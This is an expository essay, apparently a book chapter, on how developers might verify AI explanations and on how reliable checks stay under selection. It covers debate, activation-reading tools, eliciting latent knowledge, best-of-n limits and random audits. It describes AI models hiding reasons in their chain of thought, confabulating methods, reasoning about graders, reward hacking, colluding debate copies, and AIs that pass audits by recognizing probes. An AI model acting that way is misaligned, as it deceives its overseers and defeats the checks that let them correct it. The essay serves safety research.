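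With this method, the helpful prover's accuracy also improved only about half as much as that of the model trained purely for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the two solved 60 and 80 percent of problems, respectively. They avoided this loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver trained only for correct answers got 57.0 percent right, and a translator that rewrote its solutions for a verifier got 56.9 percent. A single prover trained much like Kirchner's reached only 22.3 percent in their smaller experiment. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

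A translator can also hide how the solver worked. Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, whatever reasons it gives. A faithful translator could therefore turn the billing AI's forty guesses into a neat derivation of the leap-year rule. The programmer would find the fix easier to check, but she would get a false idea of how the AI found it.

### Faults that neither side can find

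Debate can fail even if both AIs know that the explainer is wrong. Suppose the explainer claims that a number with several hundred digits is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but doesn't reveal its factors. The explainer divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but finding out which would take far longer than either AI has. The opponent has to guess a range, which the explainer then divides into ten in the same way. Because the opponent has to guess again each round, it will almost certainly end up disputing a true claim.

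Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments. It could affect the billing program too. The company's accounts might show that some rule is producing wrong dates, but nobody can tell which of thousands of interacting rules is at fault.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation. These debates avoid the problem by making the explainer write out its whole argument in a form that a person could judge. For the billing program, the explainer would have to document every part of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

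*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep debates short. The opponent becomes an estimator, which gives the probability that each claim is true and no longer has to find the false one. The explainer, or prover, then picks one claim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. The two debate that claim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

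Suppose the prover makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover picks one and bets that the estimate is too low. It gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so its expected gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The estimator can also tell that one of the ten claims must be false, so it gives the overall conclusion a probability near 0, and the prover earns almost nothing for asserting that conclusion. If all ten claims were true and the prover could tell that they were, the prover would be certain to gain 0.1 by betting against any of these estimates. In both cases, the estimator does best by giving honest probabilities.

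Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, using not much more computation than the prover. For an honest prover to win, it must be able to work out whether each of its claims is true, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in individual claims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a *ρ* × *ε* chance of being wrong, where *ρ* measures how fragile the argument is.

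An argument that needs all ten of its claims to be true has a *ρ* of 10, so a 1 percent error in each claim can add up to a 10 percent error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this argument with a survey of studies in which two thirds find that a drug works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives a *ρ* of 4 however many studies there are.

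The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1 ÷ *ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the debate. With three levels, the reward is 1/256 when *ρ* is 4 but only 1/10,000 when *ρ* is 10. The estimator's probabilities must be accurate enough that a dishonest prover can't earn that much from small errors, so the resources needed to debate an argument grow quickly as the argument becomes more fragile.

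The method will therefore reject some arguments that are correct but unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish them from false arguments of the same form. An explainer for the billing program could make its case more stable by providing many overlapping tests, so that a mistake in one wouldn't matter much.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, which the July 2026 revision corrects. The proof treats the person's final judgment as the truth. It protects her from arguments too large to examine, but not from a single claim that is small enough to examine and still fools her.

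### When rivals reveal the truth

Economists have studied competing persuaders for much longer than AI researchers have. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, consider informed parties who can withhold facts but can't lie. Even a listener who takes every report at face value will reach the right decision if, for every wrong decision, some party would prefer the right one. That party has a reason to reveal whatever the others left out.

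*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) returns to the setting in which a prosecutor won convictions of 60 out of 100 defendants when only 30 were guilty. It shows that adding a rival doesn't always bring out more information. But if each persuader, acting alone, can add any further evidence that the group could produce, competition can't bring out less than the persuaders would reveal by acting together.

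A defence lawyer who can order any test would stop that prosecutor. The judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, so the defence gains from any further test that could bring it below 0.5. When the probability is below 0.5, she acquits, so the prosecutor gains from any test that could raise it to at least 0.5. Both lawyers run out of useful tests only when the judge is certain of guilt or innocence, so she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits the other 70.

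The opponent in the billing debate likewise needs to be able to run the tests the explainer left out. It should have the code, the requirements and real invoices, including those of the customer with a different calendar. It also needs a record of the explainer's attempts, or it can't prove that the explainer's account of its diagnosis is false.

A second copy of the explainer, used as its opponent, is likely to miss the same things as the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a fault 20 percent of the time. Both miss it 4 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20 percent of the time if they always make the same mistakes, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing.

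The copies may also have a reason to cooperate if training has given both an aim beyond winning, such as getting their code into use. The opponent might then give up a win to help get the explainer's change accepted, and Milgrom and Roberts's condition would fail because neither AI would prefer the right decision. The reward for winning gives the copies no reason to cooperate, because whatever one gains the other loses. Irving and colleagues add that remembering past debates doesn't change the best strategy as long as the game stays zero-sum, but this doesn't cover aims beyond winning.

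Khan's copies of GPT-4-Turbo did compete when instructed to, but Khan and colleagues point out that such models tend towards honesty and that nobody knows whether debate would work with deceptive ones. A developer who relies on an AI opponent could choose a model with different training, which would be less likely to share the explainer's blind spots or aims. The developer could also plant faults in some of the changes and see whether the opponent reports them.

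## Can an explanation be checked against the AI's own computation?

The computation itself is the most complete record of how the billing AI arrived at its fix. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and developers can read or change any of them. They could therefore base the score *S*(*e*) on how well what *e* implies about the computation matches what they find there, regardless of the programmer's opinion of *e*. An AI that searched for the highest score would then gain by describing itself accurately, at least where the measurement is sound.

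### What stated reasoning leaves out

The easier option is to read a model's chain of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a model switched to the hinted answer, checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded a hinted wrong answer. The models learned to give that answer more than 99 percent of the time, but in most of the settings their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

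A model can use hints like these without writing anything down. Omitting steps would be harder in a long calculation that the model can only do by writing them out, so the figures may overstate how much it omits on harder tasks.

Asking a model afterwards how it reached an answer doesn't reliably help. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) confirmed that a small Llama model couldn't answer certain questions about large prime numbers on its own, then gave it the answers as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to make up a clever method instead.

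Newer models leave things out too. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers who examined Claude Opus 4.8's activations during its training found cases where it appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Predicting a neuron from a description

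*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known early method for scoring explanations by internal activity. The method explains single neurons, units of the network whose activity is one number for each word of a text. First, GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activity and writes a short description, such as "days of the week". Then GPT-4, given only the description and some text, predicts the neuron's activity at each word. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

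Suppose a neuron's real activity over six words is 8 at "Wednesday", 6 at "Philadelphia" and 0 elsewhere. From the description "days of the week", GPT-4 predicts 10 at "Wednesday" and 0 elsewhere. The correlation between the predicted and real activity is 0.76. It would have been 1 if the neuron's activity at "Philadelphia" had been 0.

The simulator in the second step is a kind of fixed listener, but a description can't score well just by sounding plausible, because the simulator's predictions have to match the neuron's real activity. OpenAI published descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model, and the vast majority scored poorly.

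Even the high scores were unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons activated for 64 percent of the texts that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50 percent of the texts that activated the neurons. One neuron described as responding to days of the week did not activate for a sentence about Thursday but did for one about Philadelphia.

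The score missed such errors because it used only ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to both "2000" and "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", five random passages will include one about 0.5 percent of the time, so the description will nearly always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong. The auditors found such errors by writing sentences that fitted each description, much as the programmer's colleague writes questions about an AI's specific claims.

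A neuron can also respond to something without affecting the model's answer. To test this, the auditors had the model complete sentences such as "The year after 2023 is" while replacing a neuron's activity with the value it had for a different year. If the model relied on that neuron for the year, its answer should have changed to fit the other year. The auditors found no evidence that the neurons played the roles their descriptions implied.

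### Training a model to predict its own changes

Experiments of this second kind can also provide training data. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, recorded how specific changes affected a model's output and trained a copy of the model to predict those effects. In one task, they replaced some of the model's internal values with those from a different sentence. In another, they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question. In its explanation, the copy had to state whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be.

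| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Fully correct about internal changes | Fully correct about removed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without this training, Qwen predicted that a hint would make a difference only 8.6 percent of the time, although the researchers had chosen questions so that it would in about half of cases. The trained copy also did better than a different model with the same training. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of "privileged access", meaning that a model can learn to explain its own workings more accurately than another model can. The copy explains the model as it was before the training, though, because the training changes the copy.

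The billing programmer could run the same kind of experiment by removing the test dates from the AI's input and having it fix the bug again. If the AI had relied on those dates, it should now write different code. A trained explainer could predict the outcome without a new run, and she could check the prediction whenever the decision was important. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

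For another task, they trained models to describe internal features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable idea. They define the best description as the one that gives the highest correlation between simulated and real activity. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's approval, but searching for the highest correlation can still select descriptions that score well because of the simulator's mistakes.

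### Putting activations into words

Explaining one neuron or one experiment at a time is slow. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them. The training used about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came next.

They then tested the oracles on models with secrets. Each of 20 models had learned to help a user guess a word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, models had learned facts about invented people, and the oracle saw only the activations for a sentence containing a person's name. It answered open questions about the facts correctly about 14 percent of the time for three open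 models and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. These secrets were not in the text, so the oracles must have got them from the activations. But the oracles were often wrong, and they had not been trained to express uncertainty.

An oracle can answer ordinary questions correctly without learning anything about the model's thinking. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. For example, if someone asks whether the billing AI thinks its fix is real, the oracle might reconstruct the AI's message and give the answer that a reader of the message would give.

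Huang, Choi and colleagues made the answers easier to inspect with a predictive concept decoder. One program, which doesn't see the question, reduces the activations at each word to 16 active concepts from a list of 32,768. A second program must answer the question from those concepts alone, so a person can look up what the answer was based on.

When asked why the Llama model refused harmful requests, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time, although the model usually cited the user's safety. A concept linked to legal matters was among the most active concepts in 48 of 50 cases. This only weakly supports the decoder's explanation, because the concept's description also covers full stops and references to future events, which could appear in harmless requests too.

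A second case provides stronger evidence. The model often answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and about 30 percent of the decoder's answers about such comparisons mentioned times and dates. Concepts related to dates were active more than 90 percent of the time. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the mistake, so these concepts seem to affect the answer.

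The short list of concepts sometimes leaves out important information. On one type of disguised harmful request, removing the limit on concepts more than tripled the decoder's success at recognizing what the model was about to do. The version without the limit was also the best at revealing the secret shortcut, but nobody can trace its answers to a few concepts.

Natural language autoencoders do without questions and labelled answers. In the version by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one copy of a model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The closer the match, the higher the reward:

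share of variance explained = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activation ÷ squared error of always guessing the average activation).

Their systems went from 0.3–0.4 before this stage of training to 0.6–0.8 after it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet and seemed to be planning to end it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description so that it was about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time, so the description had captured something that influenced the poem.

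The descriptions also contained false details. For a passage about a dynasty, a description might wrongly say that the passage mentions a particular king. The objective allows this because naming that king may still help the second copy rebuild an activation about the dynasty. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well the reconstruction score detects such errors. True descriptions always scored higher than descriptions of other activations. But they scored higher than fluent versions of themselves with one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. A higher score is therefore only weak evidence that a description's details are true.

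More training doesn't necessarily help. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continued, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, the descriptions became worse at revealing how a model did arithmetic without writing out the steps and when a text's author had lived, while the reconstruction score kept rising.

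Bazzani and Mossing also had another language model reward claims it could verify and penalize false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, since a hedged claim is harder to prove false. Using the reward only for a short final phase made the claims more accurate without making them vague. Neither longer training nor any of their changes made the descriptions better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done without the hint. If so, the programmer would learn more by removing the test dates and running the AI again.

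### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a deeper problem with training on labelled answers. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. The AI predicts what the cameras will show after each possible action, and chooses actions after which people would judge the diamond safe. One such action might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal model of the vault may include the theft, but the predicted video looks normal.

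The developers therefore train a reporter, a part of the system that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They label cases where they are sure of the answer and reward the reporter for matching their labels. At least two kinds of reporter would do well, one that translates what the AI knows and one that works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

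| What happens | What the camera shows | Reporter that translates | Reporter that predicts the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief leaves a picture | A diamond | No | Yes |

If the training data include only the first two kinds of case, both reporters get perfect scores, so the data don't determine which one the developers will get. Labelling mistakes can favour the reporter that predicts people's beliefs. Suppose 5 of 1,000 training cases involve a hidden picture and the labellers mark all 5 as safe. The reporter that translates then scores 995, while the one that predicts people's beliefs scores 1,000.

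Better labellers would catch more thefts, but a reporter could then learn to predict what those labellers would believe. The developers could also prefer the simpler reporter, expecting translation to be simpler than predicting a person. But translation could be more complicated if the AI's representation of the vault has little in common with human ideas about diamonds. Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for a plausible situation in which each of a series of proposals fails. These situations show that good results on labelled cases can't rule out the wrong reporter, but not that training would usually produce it.

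Activation oracles are reporters of this kind. Their success with secret words is encouraging, because a reader of the text alone would not have known the answers. However, the researchers could check those answers because they had planted the secrets themselves. They would not be able to check an answer about a theft that no person could detect.

### Explanations that imply a number

A stricter approach requires the explanation to support a bound or an estimate of the AI's behavior that a computer can calculate, rather than scoring the explanation's wording. For example, the calendar repeats every 400 years, or 146,097 days. If the billing code depends only on a date's place in this cycle, checking the 146,097 invoice dates in one cycle proves the code right for every date. The explanation is the claim that the code depends only on the date's place in the cycle. If that claim is false, the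 proof fails, however convincing the claim sounded.

Jason Gross and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They studied 151 small models that had learned to pick the largest number from a short list, and wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof that a model was right at least a certain share of the time. A model that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Running them all gives the model's exact accuracy but doesn't explain how it works. An explanation of how the model compares two numbers might reduce the work to checking 64², or 4,096, pairs. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and that more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds on its accuracy.

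The main obstacle is that small errors add up. Suppose a model's top-scoring answer leads by 1 point, and the explanation leaves out three minor effects that could each shift the lead by up to 0.4. These effects may nearly cancel, but a proof has to allow for all three reducing the lead, by a total of 1.2 points, so it can't guarantee the right answer. A large language model has far more such effects.

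ARC hopes to avoid this with heuristic explanations, which support a best estimate instead of a proof. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by an ARC researcher, describes the aim as analysing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to estimate how often the model will do something disastrous, instead of waiting for examples. If a model fails on one input in 10 million, a developer who tries a million random inputs has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure.

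Suppose the model fails only when two internal signals are both on, and each is on for one input in 3,000. If nothing connects the signals, the best estimate is one failure in 9 million inputs. But if the first signal always switches on the second, the true rate is one in 3,000. If the explanation leaves out that connection, the estimate will be far too low.

ARC has a method for estimating the average output of certain simple networks more efficiently than sampling does. It works on average over networks with random weights, which contain no learned structure. For trained networks, the explanation has to supply that structure, and the researcher says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He adds that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC also expects to need to follow the whole training process, because someone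 could scramble a finished network so thoroughly that nobody could work out its structure.

It is also hard to decide what needs explaining. A model may follow "Barack" with "Obama" only because its training text did, with no deeper reason to find in the network. But if developers could also accept "the model behaves well when asked" without explanation, an AI that only pretended to behave well would pass the check. ARC proposes learning facts about the outside world from samples, since the outside world hasn't been optimized to fool anyone, and deriving the model's behaviour from its weights. ARC has done little concrete work on this part.

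In the vault example, ARC wants to detect when a good result happens for the wrong reason. The explanation would cover why the camera normally shows a diamond, and an alarm would go off if a different process produced the same picture. This method would not need a reporter. But nobody has stated the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture, and the ARC researcher doubts that anyone there can explain how it would work.

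### When a faithful explanation is too strange to follow

ARC's explanations would be mathematical objects, perhaps about as large as the model itself, that a computer would turn into estimates. ARC does not expect people to read them. The programmer would not need to follow the calculation to act on an estimate that the billing code will misdate one invoice in 9 million. But someone must first define a misdated invoice precisely enough for a computer to recognize one. This is possible for due dates but much harder for a claim like "the plan is safe" or an argument about what people owe to future generations.

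For those cases, she would need a shorter version in words, and a person or a program has to choose what to leave out. A program that keeps whatever best matches the activations may leave out what she needs. Suppose nine facts about an invoice account for 70 percent of the variation in an activation, while "this date comes from the test suite" accounts for 1 percent. A description with room for only nine facts would omit the one about the test suite, which is the only one that would make her reject the change.

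Long records cause a similar problem. Describing the activation at every word takes too much computation, so Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over stretches of text. This helped reveal when a model had made something up, because the signs lasted through the whole false passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mainly at one point, and each activation counts for only 1/256 of an average over 256. Someone choosing the length of the stretches would have to know what kind of thing they were looking for.

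She could keep the explanation at full length and ask questions about it, but she would again need a reporter to translate the AI's knowledge into answers she understands. Some of that knowledge may have no translation. OpenAI noted in 2023 that a neuron might represent a concept that people have no words for. An AI could predict everything that happens in the vault without representing a diamond as a separate object. A complete and accurate account of its computation would then include nothing about whether the diamond is there.

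## How far can a check be relied on before the AI is selected to pass it?

A developer can use a check, such as a quiz about the code or a reading of the AI's activations, to measure an AI's explanations or to reward them. Unlike measuring, rewarding changes the AI, which may learn to pass the check without explaining anything better. Developers can easily drift from measuring to rewarding, because one who dislikes the result and trains another AI has begun to select for passing the check.

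### Retraining until something passes

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott (2025) imagines a developer whose training ideas produce an aligned AI only 10 percent of the time. A test passes 90 percent of aligned AIs and 10 percent of misaligned ones, but a misaligned AI needs only a tiny change to pass. If the developer penalizes failure during training, training will probably make that change. After that, an AI that passes still has only about a 10 percent chance of being aligned.

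Suppose the developer instead runs the test after training, throws away any AI that fails, and tries another idea. The odds that the AI that finally passes is aligned are

(10 ÷ 90) × (90 ÷ 10) = 1,

or 50 percent. MacDermott concludes that using such a test to reject AIs is a good idea and using it to train them is doomed.

Rejecting AIs that fail the check still selects for AIs that pass it, though. A developer who makes one attempt has a 9 percent chance of ending up with a misaligned AI that passed, and an 82 percent chance of having no AI to use. If the developer keeps trying until an AI passes, the chance of ending up with a misaligned one rises to 50 percent.

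The 50 percent figure also depends on the ideas failing independently. A commenter objected that alignment may be easy, in which case many ideas work, or hard, in which case almost none do. Suppose these cases are equally likely, and that 20 percent of ideas work in the first and none in the second. If the first AI tested passes, it still has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If nine AIs fail and the tenth passes, the tenth has only about a 21 percent chance, because nine failures suggest that none of the ideas works. A developer who reports a pass should therefore also report how many AIs failed before it.

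Developers also use earlier scores to choose what to try next, which makes them more likely to find an AI that passes for the wrong reason than if they chose at random. MacDermott accepts this, but thinks the problem is much smaller in practice than when developers train on the test directly.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that some checks are more useful in training and others in reserve, and that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment later. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training against an imperfect check can help produce the behaviour developers want. Combining these views, a developer could train the billing AI on quizzes about its code and reserve a second check, which compares its explanations with the record of its attempts. This works only if learning to beat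 the quiz doesn't also teach the AI to beat the comparison.

### A limit on what selection can do

Selection among a single model's explanations has a simple limit. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of its explanations is misleading, and it writes 100 and sends the one with the highest score. The winner can be misleading only if at least one of the 100 is. The chance of that can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, 100 × 0.001, or 10 percent. If the candidates are independent, it is

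1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5 percent.

This holds for any score, even one that always prefers a misleading explanation, so nobody has to know how the persuasion works.

How close the real figure comes to the limit depends on where the misleading explanations rank. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives the exact probability that each output is chosen. If we arrange all the possible explanations in order of score along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability, then choosing the best of *n* is like choosing the highest of *n* random points on the line. Explanations that fill the stretch from *a* to *b* are chosen with probability *b*ⁿ − *a*ⁿ. When *n* is 100, misleading explanations are chosen 9.5 percent of the time if they fill the top thousandth of the line, but almost never if they fill a thousandth in the middle.

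*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies what happens when a filter removes bad candidates before a score picks the winner. In its worst case, the score always prefers the bad candidates that the filter missed. Suppose 1 in 1,000 explanations is misleading and a colleague's check removes 90 percent of those. About 1 in 10,000 is then misleading, and the chance that a misleading one wins among 100 candidates falls to at most 1 percent. With 10,000 candidates, however, a misleading one could win 63 percent of the time. The check therefore allows about ten times as many candidates for the same risk.

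MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as what a person would likely do, and picks one at random from the top few percent. The quantilizer has the same 10 percent limit, but the limit doesn't rise with the number of candidates.

Here the base distribution is the unselected model. Of 100,000 explanations, about 100 are misleading, and the top 1 percent contains 1,000. Even if all 100 misleading ones are in the top 1,000, a random pick lands on one only 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10 percent, of the time. In general, choosing from the top 1 percent can make an explanation at most 100 times as likely as before:

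chance of a misleading explanation ≤ 0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 10 percent.

Taylor proves the same for costs, so the expected cost of relying on this quantilizer is at most 100 times that of relying on the base distribution. With a million candidates, the highest-scoring explanation could almost always be misleading, but a random choice from the top 10,000 would be misleading at most about 10 percent of the time.

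The quantilizer gives up some of the benefit of a long search. In the normal *T* + *B* model from earlier, an explanation from the top 1 percent has an expected *T* of about 1.2, compared with 2.2 for the best of a million. The limit applies to good explanations too, so if only 1 in 10,000 is clear enough for the programmer to follow, the quantilizer will send such an explanation at most 1 percent of the time.

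### Trying less hard

A quantilizer is one attempt at mild optimization. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI that is told to paint a car pink and doesn't keep working to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

Setting a target does not ensure this. If the billing AI is allowed to send any explanation that the programmer would rate at least 8 out of 10, it could still send the one she would rate highest. It could also build another program to find that one. Arbital warns that an AI that accepts any good enough plan may accept a plan to maximize. A quantilizer is less likely to build a maximizer if doing so is very rare in its base distribution.

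According to Arbital, quantilizing isn't quite what people want, partly because good outcomes may also be rare in the base distribution. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a reply in a 2026 discussion on Forethought's newsletter. A developer can still sample explanations from an ordinary model and choose at random from the best ones. This limits the choice of explanation but doesn't change what the model learned earlier.

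### Where the 1 in 1,000 comes from

Both limits depend on how often the unselected model misleads. If the rate is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the best of 100 explanations could be misleading 63 percent of the time, and the quantilizer's limit would be 100 percent, which is no protection. A model already trained on approval scores may have a high rate before anyone chooses among its explanations.

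An average can also hide dangerous tasks. Suppose the model misleads in 1 of 10 explanations on 1 task in 100, and never on the rest. Its average rate is 1 in 1,000, so the 10 percent limit holds across all tasks together. But on the dangerous tasks, the explanation chosen as the best of 100 could nearly always be misleading.

The limits also cover only one round of selection. If developers train the model to imitate its selected explanations, the new model could mislead 9.5 percent of the time. Picking the best of 100 explanations from that model could then yield a misleading one more than 99.9 percent of the time.

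Some tricks need several misleading messages. If a trick needs two in a row, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance, the trick succeeds once in a million attempts. If selection raises each chance to 1 in 10, the trick succeeds once in 100 attempts, or 10,000 times as often. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### What happens with real scores

These limits describe the worst possible score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how learned scores behave, using one large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then used these to choose or train a language model's answers. The result was overoptimization, meaning that as the optimization got stronger, the smaller model's score kept rising while the large model's score rose and then fell.

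They measured the strength of selection by how far it moves the distribution of answers from the original model's, a quantity called KL divergence. For the best of *n*, it is

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*,

which gives 3.6 for 100 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. With *d* as the square root of KL, the large model's score followed

*R* = *d* × (*α* − *βd*),

where *α* and *β* depend on the smaller reward model and its training data. The score peaks at *d* = *α* ÷ 2*β* and returns to its starting point at twice that distance, where KL is four times as large. If the peak came at 100 candidates, a search through about 5 million would wipe out the whole gain. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from searches of up to 1,000 candidates and then confirmed it with 60,000. They also point out that independent, normally distributed errors can't produce such a fall, so some other kind of error must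 have been at work.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain conditions true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. A developer who can measure true quality on a sample can therefore look for the peak and stop strengthening selection there. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead proposes changing how answers are selected, by lowering the scores of unusual answers, on which a reward model is least reliable.

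Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more preference data helps. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Selection can therefore get stronger only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data. When data are the limit, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support takes about a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons and searches of up to 8,192 answers, and the predicted dependence on *M* fitted well. They have not yet tested it with human preferences.

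Both experiments used a larger model in place of human raters. In the billing example, that model's score corresponds to the programmer's approval, not to whether the fix is real. The experiments measure how a model trained to copy the raters goes wrong when an AI is optimized to score well on it, but not the raters' own mistakes.

### Auditing explanations at random

Someone has to measure how often the model misleads before relying on a limit of this kind. A probe, in the sense used here, is a thorough check of one explanation. Suppose 5 percent of explanations are misleading and a probe exposes 60 percent of the misleading ones it examines. A probe of a random explanation then finds a problem with probability 0.05 × 0.6, or 3 percent. The chance that 100 probes all find nothing is

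(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ = 4.8 percent.

A clean audit is therefore good evidence against a rate of 5 percent, but poor evidence against lower rates. If 1 percent of explanations mislead, 100 probes will find none of them 55 percent of the time. If 1 in 1,000 mislead, a 95 percent chance of finding one takes about 5,000 probes.

Suppose the AI can recognize a share *r* of the explanations that someone will probe, and is honest in those cases. The chance that each probe finds a problem then falls from 3 percent to 3 percent × (1 − *r*).

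| Share of probes the AI recognizes | Chance that 100 probes find nothing |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Half | 22% |
| 90 percent | 74% |
| All | 100% |

If the AI recognizes every probe, a million probes will reveal no misleading explanations, even though almost 5 percent of its other explanations mislead. MacDermott gives a similar example. Bob wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker, so he puts up a poster offering it to anyone who can say a certain phrase in French. A passer-by who speaks no French looks up the phrase and wins. Alice instead stops strangers without warning and asks them to translate the phrase, and she finds a real French speaker.

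Training on an audit's results can also ruin the audit, even if the AI can't recognize its probes. Suppose 5 of every 100 explanations mislead, and the probes can expose 3 of them but miss the other 2. If training removes only the kind the probes catch, the audit will find nothing even though 2 in 100 still mislead. It will also find nothing if the AI learns to replace that kind with the kind the probes miss, and then 5 in 100 will still mislead.

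### Keeping evaluations out of training

Developers already withhold some tests from training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that three kinds of training each helped reduce Claude's misalignment rate on held-out "honeypot" evaluations, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, discusses the risk that its evaluations leaked into training or became targets. Three days after the report's date, Anthropic clarified that it had deliberately tried to defeat only one key component of its training monitoring.

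Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argued in a critique of the report that success at aligning a model and success at assessing it may not be independent. If Mythos Preview were misaligned after training, the assessments would probably be less reliable too. The audit calculation has the same weakness, because the 60 percent catch rate might come from tests on harmless models with planted faults, and an AI with a reason to hide could be harder to catch.

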